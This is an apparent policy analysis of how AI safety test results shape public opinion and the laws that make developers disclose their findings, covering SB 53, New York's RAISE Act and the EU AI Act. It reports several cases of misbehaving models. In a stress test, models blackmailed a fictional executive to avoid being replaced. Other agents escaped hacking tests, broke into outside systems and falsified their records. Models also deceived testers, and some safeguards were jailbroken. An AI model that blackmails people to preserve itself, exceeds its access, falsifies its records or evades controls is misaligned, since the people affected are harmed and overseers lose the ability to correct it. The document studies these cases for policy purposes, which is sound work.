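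Stronger signs of an effect appeared in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the same month, followed a week of public warnings about AI. But warnings from executives or politicians are not test results, and people who heard both could not easily say which worried them.

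According to Navigator, the share of people who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October. The findings may therefore have done more to make people care about AI than to change their opinion of it. AI had room to rise as a priority, since in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put it among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The election campaign is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise, since candidates were talking about AI more each month.

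### What else moved opinion

Concern about job losses is one alternative explanation for the rise in worry before April 2026. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, a larger increase than in the share who answered "more harm than good". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that both shares also rose among its respondents between 2025 and 2026, from 31% to 39% for "more harm than good" and from 73% to 79% for expected job losses. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, but that question covers all businesses that use AI, not just those that build it.

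Fears about job losses do not fully explain the growing concern about AI. When YouGov (2025) repeated questions from March 2025, more people expected AI to harm society and more feared it could end the human race, even though fewer thought it would cut jobs in their own industry.

Views of AI have also shifted differently across political groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence stayed at about 46%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives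 barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

If test results were the main influence, they would probably have moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction. The change of president between the two Rutgers surveys is a simpler explanation for the reversal. However, the two groups may have interpreted the same results differently, or their news sources may have covered different results.

### The seven-country study

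Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at what kind of regulation people want. They published the study in July 2026, but the survey took place in December 2025, before any of the 2026 findings. It covered 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features:

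- its purpose, either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- who would write the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- whether the rules would be national or international.

Every respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate each one's effect on the choice. They measured this by how often people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over all combinations of the other two.

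People's strongest preference was for proposals that aimed at safety rather than innovation. They chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the others, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government over private authority and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant. Opinion was more divided on who should write the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. One reason may be that trust in government to regulate AI varies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in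 Southeast Asia trust their governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation at all, on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People who saw AI as a greater risk agreed more strongly, as did people who knew more about it. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms did not significantly predict the answer.

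If this holds more widely, companies may not be able to reduce pressure for regulation by earning trust. A person can trust Anthropic and still want rules for it, just as airline passengers can trust the pilot and still want the plane inspected. A test result could also increase demand for regulation by making AI seem more dangerous, without making people think less of the company that published it.

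The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it shows only a correlation, so people who already want regulation may describe AI as risky for that reason. In a planned test, the researchers found that people who see more risk have a stronger preference for safety, but they did not randomly assign people's sense of risk there either. The study also covered uses of AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than the release of frontier models.

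### The blackmail experiment and its coverage

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a stress test in which models resorted to blackmail. In the best-known version, run on 16 models from several developers, the model managed email at a fictional company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%.

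Those rates come from a set-up designed to leave the model few other options, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. It also reported that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where its reasoning treated the situation as real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The model may behave worse when it treats a situation as real, so the artificial set-up is not a reason to dismiss the result.

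TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". It included the important finding that the behaviour was not unique to one company's models, but left out that the test was set in a fictional company and that the models lacked alternatives. The words "will resort" also made a result from special conditions sound like a general prediction. The article explained the set-up and said that Anthropic considered blackmail unlikely in ordinary use, but many people only see headlines.

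On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited the blackmail tests at a House committee hearing on competition with China to argue for work on safety. So lawmakers heard about the finding from the company that had published it and wanted them to take it seriously. It is hard to link any particular government decision to the experiment.

By September, an opinion poll had included blackmail as an example of dangerous AI use. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

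The questionnaire doesn't mention Anthropic, but the example most likely comes from Anthropic's experiment. If so, the poll's version differs considerably from the original finding. In the experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional executive on its own initiative, whereas the poll described AI that might "be used" to harm real users. The 63% also doesn't measure how many people feared blackmail, because anyone worried only about biological weapons would have said yes too.

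Polls like this can make a finding seem more influential than it is, because the question itself gives respondents the alarming example. Advocates can then cite the answers as evidence of public concern.

### Whether disclosure reassures or alarms

Developers and governments often assume that publishing safety tests builds public trust. A company that admits a fault shows that it looks for faults and doesn't hide them, so people may reasonably believe it more when it next reports a good result. If this is right, people who learn that a company published a bad result and acted on it should trust that company more than people who heard nothing do, and more than they trust competitors that published nothing. Demand for new laws should also stay level or fall. The experts who praised OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra partly fit this pattern, although several still wanted independent oversight.

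Bad results may instead mainly alarm people. Most readers cannot judge whether a company tested carefully, but they can easily understand that its model lied or broke into a computer. If alarm is the main effect, disclosures should raise perceived risk and demand for regulation, lower trust even in companies that disclosed nothing, and make the company that tests most look the most dangerous.

Earlier research gives the second hypothesis some support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviews studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. Its own analysis of a German survey from June 2023 found that support for legal rules depended strongly on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. A bad test result could therefore have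 different effects in different countries. It may reassure people that the system works if they believe a regulator is already dealing with the problem, but persuade them that they need a regulator if they don't see one.

The two hypotheses can also both be true. A disclosure might lower trust in the whole industry, while the company that made it loses less trust than its rivals do, or less than it would have lost from a leak. Polls about "AI companies" can't show this, because respondents have to give a single answer about all the companies, whether they admire one company's openness or were frightened by its disclosure.

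### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could separate these effects by showing randomly chosen groups different information and then asking them all the same questions. Researchers have run many such experiments on AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which 12.4% used survey experiments and nearly 60% used ordinary surveys. But its search ended in early 2025, before most of the findings in question. No published experiment seems to isolate how the results of frontier safety tests affect trust in developers or demand for regulation.

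Such an experiment would need at least five groups. All would read the same short description of a new AI model and its developer, with these differences:

- no mention of safety tests
- the developer reports that the model passed its tests
- the developer reports that the model deceived testers, and says it has fixed the problem
- the developer reports the same fault and fix, and an outside evaluator confirms that the fix works
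- an outside evaluator reveals the same fault and fix after the developer had kept quiet.

All participants would then rate the danger of AI, their trust in this developer and in AI companies generally, and their support for compulsory testing. If people who read the developer's own admission trusted it more than people who read nothing about tests, that would be strong evidence that disclosure reassures people. If they trusted it less, but still more than people who learned that it had kept quiet, disclosure would reduce trust, but by less than getting caught. Comparing responses to the admission with and without the evaluator's confirmation would measure the effect of independent confirmation.

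Each group would need about 1,570 people, or 7,850 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of people hold a given opinion. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 4,360 per group. The researchers should also ask the same people again several weeks later, because an effect that lasts only a few minutes would matter little for policy.

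Given the blackmail coverage, it would be useful to have half of the participants who read about a fault also read a sentence explaining how artificial the test was. If they were much less alarmed than the other half, much of the public reaction to such findings would be due to how journalists and companies present them. Even a good experiment would overstate how much these findings affect the public, because participants have to read findings that most of them would otherwise never see.

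### The November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, but the results are weak evidence of how safety findings affected public opinion. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters who wanted lower bills could have chosen the same candidate as voters who feared rogue agents.

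Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the vote. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Only 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. The Democratic victory is therefore hard to read as a verdict on AI. In Navigator's October poll, 21% of people put AI among their top five issues, compared with 61% for the cost of living and 44% for jobs and the economy.

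Local votes on data centres had much clearer results. Voters opposed data centres in nearly all 41 ballot measures, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Opponents mainly complained about bills, water and air pollution, not about whether a model deceives its testers. Pollsters sometimes combine AI regulation and data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported majorities for regulating AI and data centres together, along with distrust of big technology companies in both parties.

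The record of campaign groups that spent money on AI policy is somewhat better evidence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, although AI did not seem to decide many races. Politicians may conclude that supporting safety rules is popular, or at least does them no harm. That could affect legislation even if few voters had a particular test result in mind.

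## Laws that require developers to report what they find

Until recently, a developer that found something dangerous in its own model could usually decide whether to tell anyone. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to report some of what they find. The two state legislatures hoped to influence public opinion as well as safety, and both laws include the untested claim that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from more information about what frontier models can do.

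Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

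The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply.

### The evidence lawmakers cited

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom called instead for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which led to an expert working group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025.

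*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would disclose their risks and internal safety findings and outsiders would test the models. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* adds that the state could keep a public register of AI incidents, as aviation regulators do. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, the working group cited models' progress in multi-step reasoning, independent action and writing code as evidence of danger. The group also warned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and misinformation.

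The laws themselves are less specific. SB 53's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and cite the working group's report and testimony at hearings, but they do not name a model, a test or a score. New York's version omits even the three examples. Less than four weeks before the working group reported, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons. Legislators may well have had such test results in mind, but neither law mentions them.

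The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore makes existing practice compulsory and adds little new testing.

The EU had less evidence of this kind because it adopted the AI Act before most current tests existed. It treated the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of danger.

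### The three sets of rules

The table compares the main duties. The New York column follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any provider of such a model |
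| Required tests | Those in the developer's own framework | Same | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Report on a new model | Public summary by the day of release | Same | Report to the EU's AI Office before release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Power to stop a release over a bad result | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
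| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and both states include the steps used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A start-up whose model exceeds 10²⁶ operations but whose revenue is below $500 million has much lighter duties. It must report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not have to publish its risk assessments. A small company with a dangerous model could therefore tell the public almost nothing about the danger. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

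### What developers must test

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them, apply safeguards and use outside evaluators, but neither state specifies which tests to run. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, California's bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe how they approach it.

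Both states require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI could once break its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, without legal consequences, but a breach can now lead to a fine. The companies can still rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but they must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

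This gives developers a reason to write vague commitments. A statement that a company "may consider" stopping development at a certain score is much harder to break than a promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases like "may consider" in frameworks from before SB 53 took effect, and the law does nothing to discourage them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer following the EU's Code of Practice could do this, though METR cautions that its example might not fully comply. In the example, the developer always examines four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It makes a full assessment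 before putting a model on the market, and generally repeats it every six months for its most capable models.

METR's example also gives outside evaluators access to reasoning traces and to versions of the model with minimal safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one the developer has already assessed. In California and New York, a developer only has to publish how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, unless its own framework had promised to use them.

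### What the public and regulators see

In both states, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a model, and can do so in a system card. The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

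Those exceptions are broad. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that under an OpenAI proposal for a federal law with similar exceptions, the developer would write the framework and the report and choose what to withhold. An annual audit would not solve this if it checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework. Khan suggests that developers also file a complete, confidential version of the report with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over what it removes. Neither state has such a procedure.

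Regulators receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. New York has a similar rule. These summaries could matter a great deal, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

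California also protects employees who assess or manage these risks. Companies may not punish them for telling the state attorney general about activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. These rules give evaluators a way to report a bad result that their managers want to ignore. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

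Under the European Code, a developer sends its report to the AI Office before launch and publishes a summary if necessary. The regulator learns more, and earlier, than it would from an American system card, though the public may learn less.

### One dangerous finding under three laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion plans to launch a new model in California, New York and Europe in April 2027. On 1 March, its testers find that novices using the model make much better plans for producing a dangerous virus than novices using only the internet. The model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, so all the rules apply.

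On 1 March the company doesn't have to report the test result to either state. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the result isn't one because nobody has been harmed. If the company's framework promises strong safeguards for models with this ability, launching without them would break the law in both states. If it promises only to consider safeguards, the company could probably launch the model unchanged and still comply with the framework. Either way, it would have to publish a summary of the assessment and the result by launch day, though it could leave out the details of the virus.

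The company also could not call the model harmless, because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but an internal report of the test would make good faith hard to claim.

The European Commission would already know about the model, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold. A company that had signed the Code would have to compare the result with its own definition of acceptable risk, strengthen its safeguards if necessary, and hold the model back if the risk was still too high. Before the launch, it would have to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office. The company would make the first judgement, as it would in California, but the Commission could reject it and restrict the model. A developer that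 had not signed would have to show in some other way that it complied with the Act.

The company could also abandon the model, as OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither state would then require it to publish the result, because the duty to publish begins with release, and the European report is due only for models going on the market. Regulators and other developers might therefore never learn of a finding serious enough to end a project.

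The differences are larger if something goes wrong after launch. Suppose the company learns on 1 June that someone has used the model to start an outbreak that has killed 60 people. It must report this to New York by 4 June, to the AI Office by 11 June and to California by 16 June. If it discovers that more people are in imminent danger, both states also require it to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

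If the outbreak killed five people, the company might not have to report it to either state. Both states' laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company could still have to report a smaller attack if it had lost control of the model, but this model did what its user asked. The European Code requires a report even if only one person dies.

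Penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. California can fine a company for several violations, but only the attorney general can sue. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026, is the main study of how California should apply SB 53. It calls the law a "critical first step". It notes that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed were documented within a year, as models found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and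 prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI.

They also think that early choices will shape how California manages these risks for years. The state has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. SB 53 left similar questions open when it required developers to write their own rules.

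One of the study's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the study's conclusions. The contributors finished their work on the study before moving, and the organisations probably hired them partly for their experience.

In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports contained much more than the summaries SB 53 requires. But both companies published long system cards before the law existed, so it is hard to credit the law for the extra detail. Its clearer effect is that failing to publish a document can now be illegal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk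 assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

Regulators can check much less. The Office of Emergency Services reads what companies send it, but SB 53 does not let it test a model or inspect a company's records. The full versions that companies must keep would be useful in a lawsuit, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem. Singer and colleagues describe the law as empowering government bodies to verify what companies say, but its text supports the critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify companies' statements and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

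Outsiders can't judge the reporting system yet either, because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office won't publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027.

The reporting system's best-known failure concerned the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is a natural reading of the law, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other clause that might have applied covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. It excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The clause arguably, but not clearly, covers agents that broke out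 of a hacking test and falsified some of their records.

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack anyway, and California later sued the company over it. The state's reporting system was supposed to warn officials of new dangers, but it did not require a report on one of the year's most important incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

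On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended much stricter rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and widen incident reporting. It also proposes letting the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation, but Newsom had already signed two bills that prepare for independent testing. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

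The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. It also attacks President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies, so the incidents were not the only motive. They are still the best explanation for why Newsom changed his position, since he had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

### A federal law could replace them

The federal government may override the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

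In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main features of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Both proposals would go further than Executive Order 14409, which made early government access voluntary.

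Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan is that Congress could remove the states' powers at once, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the federal tests. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Until the tests are ready, developers might have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until then.

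### Whether to wait for evidence

These laws are also an attempt to settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Newsom took one side of the debate in his 2024 veto, arguing that rules should follow from what researchers can show about real systems. People who share this view worry that legislators guessing at future dangers will burden useful products and miss the real problem. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 on similar grounds, because the law leaves developers room to experiment while giving the state data on risks as they emerge.

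*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help to produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts more emphasis on the danger of delay. It points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more proof. AI developers hold much of the evidence themselves, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for companies to publish results that would lead to stricter rules.

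SB 53 fits what these positions have in common. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. Singer and colleagues also argue that governments should first require companies to reveal what they know, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave the public exposed.

The Hugging Face case shows a flaw in how California carried out this plan. A law meant to provide early evidence should require reports of near misses, but SB 53 mostly requires reports of deaths, injuries and disasters. Those reports will arrive too late to help settle whether the danger is real. The amended RAISE Act defines reportable incidents the same way, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

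If a wider definition made companies report every agent that broke a minor rule, officials could miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Defining the right cases is also hard. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. One workable rule for AI might require a report whenever a model gets unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would have covered the summer's break-ins without covering every failed test.

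The two sides would agree more easily if they asked for stronger evidence for stricter rules. A confidential report takes a developer a few days, so a plausible danger is reason enough to require one. Blocking a release can harm a company far more and keep a useful product from millions of people, so a government should need stronger evidence, such as a test that independent evaluators have repeated. California sensibly began with the less burdensome kind of rule, but it set the threshold for incident reports almost as high as one might for a ban.

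## How often outside findings lead to action

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to disclose their own risk assessments, but neither law requires a developer to respond when an outsider finds something dangerous in its model. Famous cases can't show how often developers respond voluntarily, because most people never hear of findings that nobody acted on. People remember the jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, because the government withdrew the model.

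*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, found no adequate public response from the company concerned to most of the serious findings it examined. The study, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, covers public reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

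### What the study counted

The researchers separated 449 reports into 1,120 distinct findings. Many of these gave a company nothing to fix, so the researchers kept only adverse findings that rested on empirical results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

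They then looked for a response to each of the 179. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and had explicitly attributed it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk.

| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 | |
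| Adverse findings they could trace to a model or developer | 211 | 18.8% of 1,120 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 84.8% of 211 |
| No specific, proportionate public response by the company | 154 | 86.0% of 179 |
| A specific, proportionate public response by the company | 25 | 14.0% of 179 |
| Documented policy uptake | 40 | 19.0% of 211 |
| Binding action | 1 | 0.5% of 211 |

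These figures are easy to misuse because their denominators differ. Dividing 25 by 1,120 to conclude that companies act on 2% of outside findings would be misleading, because most of the 1,120 did not call for action. The 14% and the 19% also should not be added, because they describe different groups and some findings may have led to both kinds of response.

Policy uptake includes reactions much weaker than a ban. For example, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview but did not require Anthropic to do anything. Of the 40 findings with documented uptake, 39 led to no binding action.

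The one binding case may well be something other than the withdrawal of Fable 5. The withdrawal happened during the study period and followed a finding from outside Anthropic, but that finding came from researchers at Amazon, which is not a government institute, a university or an evaluation organisation.

### Fixes that leave no public record

Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, because the details would help attackers or an admission could help someone suing it. It may also announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the flaw. The study would count both cases as having no response.

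Nobody outside the companies knows how often they quietly fix findings. If they had fixed a quarter of the 154 findings this way, they would have acted on about 35% of the 179. They would need to have fixed 65 of the 154, or about 42%, for the true rate to pass half. That is possible for jailbreaks, but less likely for findings about deception or dangerous abilities, which are harder to fix.

The study also leaves out findings that never became public. UK AISI keeps many of its results confidential and tries to brief developers before a release, when problems are easiest to fix. If companies respond to these private briefings more often than to public findings, public reports understate how responsive they are.

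Some companies also had little time to respond, since a finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study appeared. Some findings may not have needed a response. A test might show that a model has become better at hacking, which every OpenAI safety framework treats as a serious hazard, while the model is still well below the threshold at which the company promises new safeguards.

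Other errors would make companies look better. A company could credit an outside evaluator for a safeguard it had already planned, and officials can cite a test to support a policy they had chosen for other reasons, so the findings may have had little influence in some of the 40 cases of uptake. A documented measure may also fail to solve the problem. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards worked, so users had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it did.

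Several steps in the study depend on judgement, especially deciding whether a risk was significant and whether the response was proportionate. Casper had previously argued that waiting for evidence can delay regulation, and also contributed to a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but having researchers with other views classify the same findings would show whether they get similar numbers.

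No developer seems to have replied publicly to the study by early December, and no detailed outside criticism of it has appeared. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. A company can accept these aims without promising to respond to each finding.

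The study found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The evidence supports this conclusion, but not the stronger claim that outside testing is useless, since companies acted on 25 serious findings even on the strictest count.

### Why companies leave findings unanswered

Some findings may never reach the companies they affect. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) described researchers who kept flaws to themselves because they lacked legal protection and had no established way to report them. Others told only one developer about a flaw that affected several. The paper proposed a standard report form, legal terms that protect good-faith research, rewards for finding flaws, and a central office that would send each report to every affected company. The office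 would also leave a record of who knew about a flaw and when, which would make it harder to excuse staying silent about it.

Outside results are also a small part of what developers consider before a release. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The visible outside testing was limited, and developers paid for some of it. The Belfer Center figures don't show how often companies act on their own tests, which led to most of the known delays. Companies may well act on these more often than on outside results, because their staff trust the methods and can repeat the test on the next version.

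The simplest reason outside findings go unanswered is that companies usually have no duty to respond. Outside evaluators get access when a company invites or pays them, so the practice depends on the goodwill of a few firms, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. Evaluators may worry that they won't be invited back if they complain too strongly about an unanswered finding.

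*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, suggests that AI evaluation should perhaps stop altogether. It argues that evaluators are not really independent, that their theory of how tests lead to change is broken, and that testing moves the burden of proof away from companies. If a model can go on sale unless someone shows that it is dangerous, evaluators with limited time and access have to prove the danger, and the company benefits whenever they fail.

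The 86% figure fits the essay's complaint that findings rarely lead to action. But stopping the tests would leave the public with even less evidence, without moving the burden of proof back to the companies. Governments would also have lacked results they used in 2026, such as UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. A better remedy is to make someone responsible for responding to the findings.

### How aviation handles an adverse finding

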